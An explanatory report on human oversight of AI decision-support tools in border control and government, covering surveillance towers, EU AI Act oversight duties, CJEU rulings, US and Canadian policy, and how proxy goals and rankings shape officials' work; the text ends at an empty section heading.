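# Human oversight of AI in border security and other high-stakes government decisions: chain of command and response time

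## What does AI do in border control, and who is supposed to decide?

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors a system and is able and authorised to correct or stop it. Governments depend on this oversight wherever they use software in serious decisions about people. Border agencies, police forces, benefit offices and armed forces now use AI to detect people, match faces, score risk and draft intelligence, while a human official still formally makes the decision. Such software is called a decision-support system. It detects, scores, ranks or recommends, and the official may override it by departing from its recommendation.

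Most of the border examples below come from the United States, where the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Within DHS, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) includes the uniformed Border Patrol, which covers the land between official crossing points. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, arrests and removes people inside the country.

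### Four kinds of use

Detection between crossing points uses the most hardware. Towers and ground sensors pick up movement where no officer is present, and software identifies what moved. Santana (2026) reports in *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* that CBP has also contracted for buried fibre-optic cables that sense movement and feed the data to AI. The main detection system is the Autonomous Surveillance Tower.

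Face matching is used to identify people. Since May 2025, CBP and ICE agents have used Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with agency records, according to FedScoop. Its technology came from CBP's checks on people entering and leaving the country. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* reports that ICE now uses it far from any border and that it makes false matches.

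Authorities often score travellers and visa applicants before meeting them. Rinaldi and Teo (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control*, describe European tools that search combined data for patterns and flag persons of interest. They also discuss algorithmic decision support, citing research on ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa. They caution that some much-discussed border AI is not in use. When they wrote, software that infers emotion or intent from a traveller's face or voice had not gone beyond testing in the EU.

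Software can also rank the cases that enforcement officers might pursue. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) mentions the nearest current example in the DHS inventory, "AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing", though that tool may not rank the tips it processes. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE has retired an older, clearer example, the Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on their risk of absconding.

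Other parts of government use AI in similar ways. The FBI doubled its AI applications in 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Benefit offices use software to score claims for signs of fraud or error before a caseworker opens the file. Military intelligence staffs use it to sift surveillance data and draft reports for commanders.

Errors cause different harm in each of these settings. A tower that classifies a cow as a person sends a patrol out for nothing, while the opposite error may leave someone alone in the desert. A wrong face match gives an armed officer the wrong name for the person in front of them.

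### How a surveillance tower works

An Autonomous Surveillance Tower is about 33 feet tall and needs no operator on site. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group that maps the towers, quotes CBP's description of how they work. The tower "scans the environment with radar to detect movement", points a camera at the spot, and runs algorithms on the picture to identify what CBP calls items of interest. Radar covers a wide area but shows little more than that something is moving, so the tower uses it to aim the camera, which has a narrow view but can show what the object is.

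The program that labels the picture is a classifier, which developers train on example images until it can sort new ones into categories. The basic categories are person, vehicle and animal, and some suppliers use finer ones. A representative of GDIT, a contractor, told Defense One (2026) about models that learn to distinguish a cow from a person, and a person with a long rifle from a person whose backpack is "full of potential contraband". The last label is a suspicion, since a camera cannot see into a backpack. The models are trained on what has turned up at the border over the past 10 or 20 years, so their labels reflect what earlier patrols noticed and recorded.

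When the classifier finds an item of interest, the tower alerts agents. Older camera systems don't send alerts, so somebody has to watch the feed. Border Patrol officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they like those older systems least for that reason. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026) explains that with autonomous towers, the alerts mean nobody has to watch continuously.

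An agent then looks at the picture. When CBP made the towers a permanent programme in 2020, it said agents have the opportunity to make the final decision on what the item is and whether it poses a threat, Construction Dive reported. The next step will vary by place and shift. In a simple case, the agent might tell a supervisor, who then sends a patrol.

### Chain of command and response time

A chain of command is the ordered line of people with authority to decide, from field officer to minister or commander, and its lowest link is the step from agent to supervisor. In the Border Patrol, it runs from agents through stations and sectors to headquarters, then to the CBP commissioner and the Secretary of Homeland Security. GAO counts eight sectors and 49 stations along the Canadian border, with each station covering about 82 miles on average. Escalation means passing a case to someone with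 more authority. An agent might escalate an alert because the group on the screen is too large for one patrol, or because the nearest patrol belongs to another station.

The Border Patrol uses both agents and non-uniformed analysts, called Law Enforcement Information Systems Specialists, to monitor surveillance technology. GAO found that the number of these specialists on the northern border was below the staffing target, and it found no plan to close the gap.

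Response time is the time from the event to effective action. The tower example illustrates each of its six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar finds movement and the classifier labels it a person | Tower |
| Alert | A message reaches the agent | Tower and network |
| Review | The agent examines the picture | Agent |
| Decision | The supervisor chooses whether to send anyone | Supervisor |
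| Dispatch | A patrol gets the order and sets out | Supervisor and patrol |
| Arrival | The patrol reaches the person | Patrol |

AI mostly speeds up detection and alert. It does much less to speed up dispatch and arrival, which depend on distance, terrain and the number of agents on shift. On the northern border, the Border Patrol had 1,948 agents at the end of fiscal year 2024, against 2,512 authorised posts. Officials in one sector told GAO that they could not staff certain zones. Equipment can also fail at the detection stage. Surveillance cameras in the Detroit sector were available about 76 percent of the time in fiscal 2024, down from about 90 percent three years earlier, because replacements for worn-out cameras were late. These were remote video cameras, not autonomous towers, but the towers also need working cameras.

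A single figure for response time therefore doesn't show how long each step takes. A tower may spot someone in seconds while the patrol may still take hours to arrive, and people have died within range of the towers, according to *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026).

Much also depends on the default action, which is what happens if no human answers within the time allowed. In the illustrative case, nobody is sent if nobody opens the alert. Designers can choose a different default. Federal procurement records from November 2026 describe drones that would leave their docking stations automatically when a tower or sensor raised an alert. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) reports that they would be in the air within five minutes, with a goal of three. The drones could then find and follow people and send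 live video to agents. CBP has not decided to buy any. If it did, and if the launch really were automatic, a drone would take off even if no agent answered the alert. The default would still send no person, and because the drones in these records carry cameras, somebody would have to travel to the scene to make an arrest or give first aid.

### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight

People often use "human in the loop" to mean only that a person is involved somewhere. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a stricter usage based on cause and effect, which depends on what the system would do if the person did nothing.

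A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Nothing happens until the person approves, and Baum and Laux compare this position to a gate. A human is on the loop when the process reaches a decision by itself but the person can step in to prevent, change or override the result, a position they compare to a switch. Their formal definitions use a default chain of events, meaning what happens when nobody outside the process intervenes. A human in the loop is a necessary link in every chain that ends in a decision, while a human on the loop is absent from the default chain and enters only by intervening.

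A system that needs a human's approval can look almost the same on a screen as one that lets a human object. Baum and Laux take an example from an older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. This reverses the default, so an official who is away from the desk blocks the action at level five but permits it at level six.

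The answer also depends on which decision is meant. In the illustrative case, the agent and the supervisor are both in the loop for sending a patrol, because no patrol leaves without them. But the tower classifies what counts as an item of interest before any human is involved, and it raises no alert for anything it labels as livestock. The statement "the tower has a human in the loop" is therefore reassuring but incomplete unless it specifies which decision the human controls.

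People on the loop can also intervene at different times. An operator who watches live can stop a decision before it takes effect, while a reviewer who reads the logs once a week can only change later decisions. Someone may also set limits in advance and revise them after seeing how the system behaves. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is over before a driver could correct it, though the driver may be able to adjust beforehand how readily the brakes engage. The equivalent for a tower would be changing how confident the classifier must be before it raises an alert.

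Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who is in a position to consciously monitor the AI and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

This is why clicking "approve" on every case may not be oversight. An agent who must click before any patrol goes out is in the loop by definition, but if she approves each alert after a glance, the patrols go where the tower would have sent them anyway, a few seconds later. She also sees only the cases that reach her. If the classifier mistakes a person for an animal, no alert appears, and she can't catch that error by reviewing the other alerts, however carefully she does it.

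Her judgment may not be very independent either. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could have reached the same judgment by other means from people whose judgment depends on how the system represents the world. A judge who receives a risk score still has the case file and the defendant in the room, while an agent at a distant desk has the tower's image and label. The image helps her check the label, but it doesn't show anything the camera never turned towards.

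This standard could be criticized as too strict, since an agent who examines each alert and refuses the bad ones is surely providing some oversight. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they worry that the roles conflict, because someone whose approval keeps the work moving is part of the process that needs watching. That seems right, but the argument is conceptual and they ran no experiment. Finding out how often officials approve alerts at a glance would require empirical evidence.

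DHS has nonetheless treated the presence of a human as a reason for lighter safeguards. According to Just Security, it judged that CBP's system for telling people, animals and vehicles apart was not "rights-impacting" because an agent reviews the output before deciding. That label would have brought extra duties. The Marshall Project reports a different rationale, that the towers only detect. Just Security objects that the tool's whole purpose is to start the events that lead to someone being found. In Baum and Laux's terms, relying on agent review in this way treats a gate as oversight without establishing whether the agent can do the job.

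### How many towers, and must they carry AI?

CBP had 803 surveillance towers in the field along US borders, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). CBP plans to add 1,497 by March 2034, which would nearly triple the network to about 2,300. One sentence of the report gives the existing number as 830, but only 803 is consistent with that total. The new towers are long-range autonomous towers for coastal and maritime areas, and CBP also intends to give its existing towers autonomous functions. Officials expect about $1 billion for this from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law of July 2025. At the end of September 2025, three years after DHS set up the programme, it still had no approved baseline for cost, schedule and performance, and testing for the future towers had not begun.

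Other counts include different sets of towers. By January 26, 2026, EFF had mapped 585 towers of all types on the Mexican border alone. CBP has deployed more than 350 standard-range AI towers made by Anduril, and in December 2025 it ordered more than 200 extended-range ones for $363 million, as Defense Daily's *CBP Awards Anduril $363 Million For Extended Range Surveillance Towers* reports.

U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025) provides $6.168 billion for border technology and related purposes. None of that money may pay for towers on the southwest or northern border unless CBP has tested them and accepted that they deliver autonomous capabilities. Santana writes that the law requires CBP to buy only autonomous towers, which is somewhat broader than the text, because the condition applies only to this money and does not ban other towers outright. Congress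 put a similar condition on a further set of CBP procurement funds in a law of April 30, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *DHS funding law quietly advances biometric, surveillance infrastructure*.

The 2025 law does not strictly require AI, although the towers that CBP is buying do use it. The law defines "autonomous" systems as those that apply AI, machine learning, computer vision "or other algorithms" to detect, identify, classify and track items of interest in real time. They must also be able to adjust what they are doing "without the active engagement of personnel" and without continuous direction. Congress has therefore required that towers bought with this money be able to run detection with nobody watching, but it has not changed who decides whether to send a patrol. Defense One reports that CBP said in 2022 that it expected autonomous systems to reduce the number of staff who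 monitor surveillance.

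## What does the law ask of the human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets detailed duties of human oversight for "high-risk" AI, a legal category that includes many uses in policing, migration and border control. Border agencies do not yet have to follow most of these duties. The Act divides them between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, here the agency that uses it. US federal policy has a comparable category, "high-impact" AI, but the dispute there is mostly about which tools belong in it.

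### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. Under the wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the agency to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

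Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do. The tower examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | At a surveillance tower, this might mean |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and surprises | Knowing that the classifier does badly in fog |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remembering that twenty correct alerts make the next label easier to accept |
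| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing what a confidence figure of 70 percent does and does not mean |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Sending a patrol to a spot where the tower reported only livestock |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Taking a faulty tower offline |

These are abilities, qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider satisfies the list by supplying a system that a trained person could override, even if no one ever does. Point (b) is particularly modest because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag. Overseers who are aware of this tendency can still show it.

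Paragraph 4 does not require a person to approve each output, either. A human on the loop could meet all five points. This is more demanding than a rule that somebody must click "approve", because the overseer has to understand the system, but less demanding in that the system may act first. Point (e) also creates a practical problem at a border. A switched-off tower sends no alerts, so halting it is safe only if somebody else is watching the ground it covered.

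### Two people for a remote biometric match

Paragraph 5 sets a stricter rule for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people by comparing a face or another trait with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks travellers against their own passports. The agency may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

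Systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt from the two-person requirement only where it is considered "disproportionate" under EU or national law. A border force is therefore not automatically exempt and cannot skip the check merely for convenience. Article 14 contains no test of what is disproportionate, so national legislatures seem to have a lot of room, and the check could apply in one member state but not in another. The Commission's summary of the article, which it marks as not legally binding, refers more loosely to exceptions in "specific law enforcement or border control scenarios".

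The check may also be fairly light where it does apply. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays", and automatically logging the two verifications could be enough. But those log entries wouldn't show whether the second person examined the faces before learning what the first had decided.

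### What the agency owes its overseers

Article 26 sets out the agency's own duties. The central one is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this sentence, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

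Authority is the word that matters most in a chain of command. Suppose an agent thinks a face match is wrong but needs a supervisor's permission to reject it. The agent may be competent to oversee the system, but the authority belongs to the supervisor, who may never have seen the two faces. The agency would have to let the agent reject matches or train the supervisor to examine them. "Support" is vaguer. It plausibly includes enough colleagues and enough time per case, but the article doesn't define it and leaves agencies free to organise their own staff.

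Agencies must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If they have reason to think that a system creates a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. These reporting duties do not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, so the regulator may learn less about a police system than about one used by a benefits office. Agencies must normally keep system logs for at least six months. A public authority must not use a system that it finds is missing from the EU's database of high-risk AI.

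An agency that uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell them so, though a separate directive governs what law enforcement has to disclose. Article 26 also bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the result of a biometric search of recorded material.

### Which border systems count, and from when

The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* sorts border AI by its intended purpose. Its examples of high-risk systems include a surveillance tower that flags people so that a patrol can respond. A system with the same sensors and detection software falls outside this category if its alerts go only to search-and-rescue coordinators and never prompt a border-control response. Presumably the category exists to protect people from the state's coercive powers. Still, the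 result is slightly odd for anyone concerned with response time, because a missed alert in a rescue system can be fatal.

A high-risk system stays high-risk even if a human makes the final assessment. One of the examples is a tool that reads licence plates and flags a named traveller as a migration risk because the journey took abnormally long. The Act exempts systems that do narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as transcribing an interview. But the Commission refuses that exemption to a system that finds people hidden in vehicles, because its alerts "drive operational action".

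These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for border control and the other listed uses. EU legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for the agencies' duties.

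Systems already in use get more time to comply. A high-risk system in service by December 2027 generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A national border force that installs an AI tower in mid-2027 could therefore run it for about three years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it. AI components of the EU's large shared databases have until December 31, 2030 if they were in service before August 2, 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

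### Passenger data: a person must check every match

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has derived requirements for human review from older laws. In June 2022 it ruled on the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking data to a Passenger Information Unit in each country. The unit compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria set in advance, to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, had challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. The CJEU (2022) upheld the directive but interpreted it as imposing strict conditions.

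The unit must individually review every positive match "by non-automated means" before passing it on. Reviewers must look for false positives and discriminatory results, and they must hold a match back if nothing in it supports a reasonable suspicion. Member states must give them clear rules and objective criteria, and the unit must document what it did. An authority that receives a match may not rely on the automated result alone to make a decision that significantly affects the passenger. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority must prefer the reviewer's result.

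That last condition goes further than Article 14, which requires that an overseer be able to override the system but doesn't cover what happens to the override. Under the judgment, officials higher up the chain of command must respect the override.

The court acknowledged a "fairly substantial number" of false positives. According to a 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, the court also held that the appropriateness of the whole scheme "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. The lawfulness of a very large automated system therefore depends partly on how well a unit's staff do a repetitive task. Like the agents who answer tower alerts, these staff never see what the software missed.

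The judgment also limits which software may do the matching. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment, its criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. A narrow reading would allow a model that engineers train once and freeze, and that a person then approves.

But the court also reasoned that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Human review could then become redundant, and passengers could lose their chance of an effective challenge in court. A fixed neural network can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so this argument would also count against many fixed models. The judgment doesn't settle whether those models are allowed.

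### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, the same court, the CJEU, considered a situation common with decision-support systems, where one organisation produces a score and another formally decides. A lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its business partners made the actual decisions. The score came from mathematical and statistical procedures, and the legal issue was automation, not AI as such.

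Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

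The German court that referred the case thought there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because SCHUFA had never told it how the score worked.

The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract (ruling reproduced in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (Scoring)*, 2024). According to a second commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a factual finding that lenders refused applicants with too low a score "in almost all cases". Because the court looked at the score's usual effect, a human signature at the end did not stop the score from counting as an automated decision.

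A visa office that refuses nearly every applicant with a red flag resembles that lender. The analogy is reasonable, but the ruling concerns a credit agency and private contracts, so a court would still have to extend it. Even then, the ruling would not cover everything border and police agencies do, because the GDPR leaves the prevention and prosecution of crime to a separate directive. Palmiotto (2024) examines systems used in migration and asylum in *When Is a Decision Automated?* and argues that the current legal definitions of automated decision-making fall short.

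Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based *solely* on automation, so an agency that adds human oversight may remove its decisions from the article's scope. De Cooman concludes that effective oversight, if it happens beforehand and for each individual, replaces the GDPR's right to information with the AI Act's right to an explanation. That seems acceptable where the oversight is real. If the reviewer approves everything, the exchange would be bad for the applicant, who is also poorly placed to find out whether the review was real.

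### The American test: "a principal basis"

The closest equivalent in the United States is M-25-21, a policy memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies across the federal government. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) sets out the memorandum's main terms and criticises how DHS applies them. Froude is a research analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, and wrote the piece in a personal capacity.

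AI is high-impact under the memo if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". An agency that uses such AI must follow minimum practices. It must assess the system's likely effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, train the people who use it, let affected people appeal, and give the public a way to comment. The memo also calls for testing before deployment, continued monitoring and suitable human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices.

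Most of the protections came from the Biden administration's earlier policy, which used the label "rights-impacting". DHS pointed to human review to keep tools out of that category, and it now does the same with the "high-impact" category. According to Froude, DHS's latest AI inventory includes several tools that the memo presumes to be high-impact, but DHS decided they were not, because it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions.

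This makes some sense, since an AI tool that contributes a small part alongside several independent sources may not need a full set of safeguards. But if Froude describes DHS's reasoning accurately, DHS has replaced the memo's test with a much easier one. An agency can use an output as a principal basis for a decision without relying on it fully, and the memo's phrase "*a* principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one.

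For the Autonomous Surveillance Tower, DHS gives a different reason, that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude replies that the tower also selects what to ignore. Agents cannot watch the whole border, so the tower's alerts determine where they go, and an arrest or even an encounter can seriously affect a migrant. She concludes that the tower's classification is the principal basis for sending a patrol. The European Commission would treat a comparable tower as high-risk for much the same reason.

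Froude also argues, more broadly, that people can't review an AI output independently because they can't unsee it. But the same is true of a colleague's tip, and if any influence were enough, almost every tool would be high-impact and the word "principal" would be redundant. Her argument about the towers is better because it doesn't depend on psychology. On a stretch of border with no patrol and no other sensor, an alert is the only reason anyone would go there.

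DHS could settle much of this by publishing the share of tower alerts that lead to a dispatch and the share of dispatches that had some other basis. The CJEU relied on similar evidence when it looked at how often a low credit score led to a refusal.

The inventory has other weaknesses as a public record. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO found a more basic problem in February 2024, before the current memo. DHS reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory but did not confirm that they were AI. Its own officials told GAO that one of the two cybersecurity uses listed was not AI.

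### The power to waive

In October 2026 DHS released an updated directive on its own use of AI, which had taken effect the month before. It keeps most of the 2025 version, including a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the directive also allows the department's chief AI officer to waive any of its requirements, including those that prohibit certain uses.

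A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center told Wilkinson that this limit is weak because a capable officer could always write a justification that explains away any conflict with those rules. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the privacy and civil rights offices have no independent review of a waiver, that DHS need not notify Congress or the public, and that a waiver never expires.

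M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so in principle it should limit what DHS can waive, but it lets the same chief AI officer waive the minimum practices for high-impact AI. One official can therefore waive the safeguards in both documents, at least as far as other law permits. The critics are describing what this official could do, and how much harm results will depend on how DHS uses the power.

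### Canada's graded approach

Canada ties human involvement to the stakes of the decision. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels. The level depends on how much the decision could affect people's rights, health or economic interests, and how lasting and reversible the effects would be.

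In Canada, a system at level I or II may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at specific points, and a human must make the final decision. DHS has treated human review as a reason to place a tool in a lower category, while Canada assigns the level first and uses it to determine whether a human must decide. The Canadian rule is easier to check, but an official can still comply with it by accepting every recommendation.

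### Does any of this set a time for review?

None of these regimes specifies how quickly an official must answer an alert or how long the official must spend on it. Some set time limits for other steps.

| Rule | Time limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | None | – |
| AI Act, Article 26 | 48 hours at most | Requesting authorisation for a biometric search of recorded material when looking for a suspect or convicted person |
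| Passenger-data judgment | "Within a short time" | Review by a court or independent body after an urgent disclosure of passenger data |
| GDPR | One month, extendable | Telling people what the organisation has done about their request, including a request for human intervention |
| M-25-21 | None for reviewing an output | – |
| Canada's directive | None for reviewing an output | – |

The article gives police 48 hours to request permission for a search, and the permission itself may arrive later. The limit doesn't cover how long officers review a match, so they could comply with it fully and still spend only two seconds on one. If the authority refuses permission, police must stop the search immediately and delete the personal data linked to it.

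A legislature could set a maximum time for answering an alert, which would help someone waiting for a rescue patrol, or a minimum time for examining it, which would help someone facing a false match. It could also set both, but the two limits conflict when staff are short, which may be one reason general AI laws avoid numerical limits. Rules for a single procedure can be more specific. For example, the rules for ETIAS travel authorisations set deadlines for handling applications.

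The EU rules may still imply a minimum review time. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it "effectively", and Article 26 requires the agency to give them the necessary support. An official who has to clear an alert every few seconds can hardly interpret each output correctly or decide when to disregard it. A regulator or court could reasonably find that an agency that set this pace had broken the Act, but it would have to decide for itself how many seconds were enough.

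## How can a system's priorities replace those of the people in charge?

An overseer can have all the training and authority that the AI Act requires and still spend the day on whatever the software prioritises. A decision-support system steers her work through its scores, the order of its list and the answers it can give. She may never have met the people who chose these features, and her commanders may not know what those people chose.

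A system's priorities can replace those of the people in charge in four ways. Designers may give the system a measurable stand-in for the real goal. A ranking may determine which cases officials see first. Disagreeing with the system may take more work than agreeing. Or leaders may remove an answer they don't want the system to give. The main documented examples here are two immigration tools, one American and one British. Both follow rules that people wrote and neither learns from data, so they are not AI in the usual sense, but the four mechanisms work the same way in systems that do learn from data.

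### A stand-in for the real goal

A border force can count apprehensions more easily than the deaths it prevented or the smuggling it deterred. If designers build a system to maximise apprehensions, it will work well only where increasing apprehensions also serves the force's real goal.

A CBP spokesperson told *The American Prospect* (Baratta, 2025) that "preventing the loss of life is core to our mission" and that surveillance technology gives the agency greater coverage to intercept people crossing. Petra Molnar of York University's Refugee Law Lab told the magazine that people take more roundabout routes to avoid surveillance, and that more of them die as a result. CBP denies this. The number of people caught near surveillance towers measures only interception, so it would not show whether surveillance leads to more deaths.

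One documented stand-in is ICE's Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), which DHS launched nationally in January 2013 to help officers decide whether to detain people during their deportation proceedings. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it works. An officer interviews the person and enters the answers, and the tool adds records from government databases, including the FBI's. It assigns points for danger to the public and for flight risk, rates each total low, medium or high, and bases a recommendation on the two ratings. The officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

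The original aim was to detain only people whose risk was serious enough to justify it. Nobody can know at intake whether someone will later abscond, so the tool scores available facts instead. At first, the facts used to score flight risk included family stability, property, legal representation and a stable address. Later versions removed the effect of community ties and based the score on the date of entry, a removal order or a visa overstay. A person could then be scored as a high flight risk just for having arrived recently.

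ICE also adjusted the scoring between December 2013 and January 2015 to accommodate supervisors who disagreed with the tool. This makes some sense because supervisors may notice things the form leaves out. But a tool tuned partly to agree with supervisors can't do much to restrain those who detain too many people. Other revisions followed changes in enforcement priorities.

Evans and Koulish were the first outsiders to obtain the algorithm. *Manipulating Risk* (2020) concludes that political preferences drove its recommendations, which ICE presented as measures of flight risk and public safety. The paper has good evidence of how the algorithm scored people, but determining whether the newer factors predicted flight any worse would require data on who absconded.

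### Two alerts and one patrol

An invented example, which does not describe CBP's software, illustrates the effect of a stand-in. A station has one free patrol and two alerts. One alert shows six people walking near a road, and the software estimates a 0.9 chance of intercepting them. The other shows one motionless person in remote country, whom a patrol has a 0.3 chance of finding.

| Alert | Expected apprehensions | Order by apprehensions | Order with life first |
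|---|---|---|---|
| Six people near a road | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | First | Second |
| One motionless person | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | Second | First |

The arithmetic is correct, and the road alert scores 18 times as high as the desert alert. A commander who puts saving lives first would reverse the order, because six people walking beside a road can probably wait, but someone lying still in the desert may not be able to.

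She could also try to combine the two aims by deciding how many apprehensions one life is worth. Suppose the motionless person has a one in five chance of dying unless a patrol comes, the six walkers are in no danger, and the patrol can answer only one alert in time. Going to the motionless person saves 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 lives on average. Going to the road yields 5.1 more apprehensions on average, so the two alerts tie if a life counts for 5.1 ÷ 0.06 = 85 apprehensions. At any lower figure, the patrol goes to the road. If the software ranks alerts by apprehensions alone, the figure is already set at zero, even though few commanders would want to approve such a figure.

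Putting life first also has drawbacks. A motionless shape may be a rock or somebody resting, and smugglers could leave a decoy to draw the patrol away. A commander might reasonably decide that some alerts are too doubtful to put first. She can only make that decision if she knows how the software orders the list, and she has no reason to ask when she sees only a list with the road alert at the top.

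### Who gets looked at first

The British tool is called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, described it to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) reports that IPIC uses "business rules", which include or exclude certain conditions, to recommend which immigration action staff might consider next. Managers can narrow the pool of records to suit their priorities, and IPIC returns the results in a prioritised order.

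A caseworker then accepts or rejects each recommendation. Even after she accepts one, nothing happens until staff enter the action in the main casework system. She is therefore a human in the loop for every action.

She has no part in deciding the order in which cases are reviewed. Suppose the rules return 400 cases and her team can review 150 this month. The other 250 wait, although no one has looked at them and decided that they should. The delay may be welcome to someone facing removal, but less so to someone who needs an official to correct a mistake in their file.

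The Home Office's argument for secrecy shows how much the order of cases matters. It told the ICO that if it published the details, people could make their cases "extremely low priority, thereby effectively evading lawful enforcement action". The Home Office also maintains that IPIC only recommends and is not an automated decision-making tool. Both statements can be true, but the second is less reassuring when a low enough rank can mean that no one acts on a case.

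The campaign group Privacy International disputes how far the tool reaches. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that training materials mention recommendations about deportations, immigration bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers the residence rights of EU citizens. The Home Office replies that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, and only picks out cases for a caseworker to progress. The ICO accepted that account after reviewing the unredacted documents, but it was ruling on what the Home Office had to disclose. It let the redactions stand, so the public still can't see what moves a case up the list. *New report* (2026), from the campaign group Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the tools now in use and includes criticism of the Home Office's secrecy from Labour and Scottish National Party MPs.

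A map can have a similar effect to a list. Froude mentions an ICE app called ELITE that maps "potential deportation targets" in an area. An officer who plans a day's work from such a map will presumably start where the marks are densest, which is where the underlying records are most complete.

### When disagreeing takes more work

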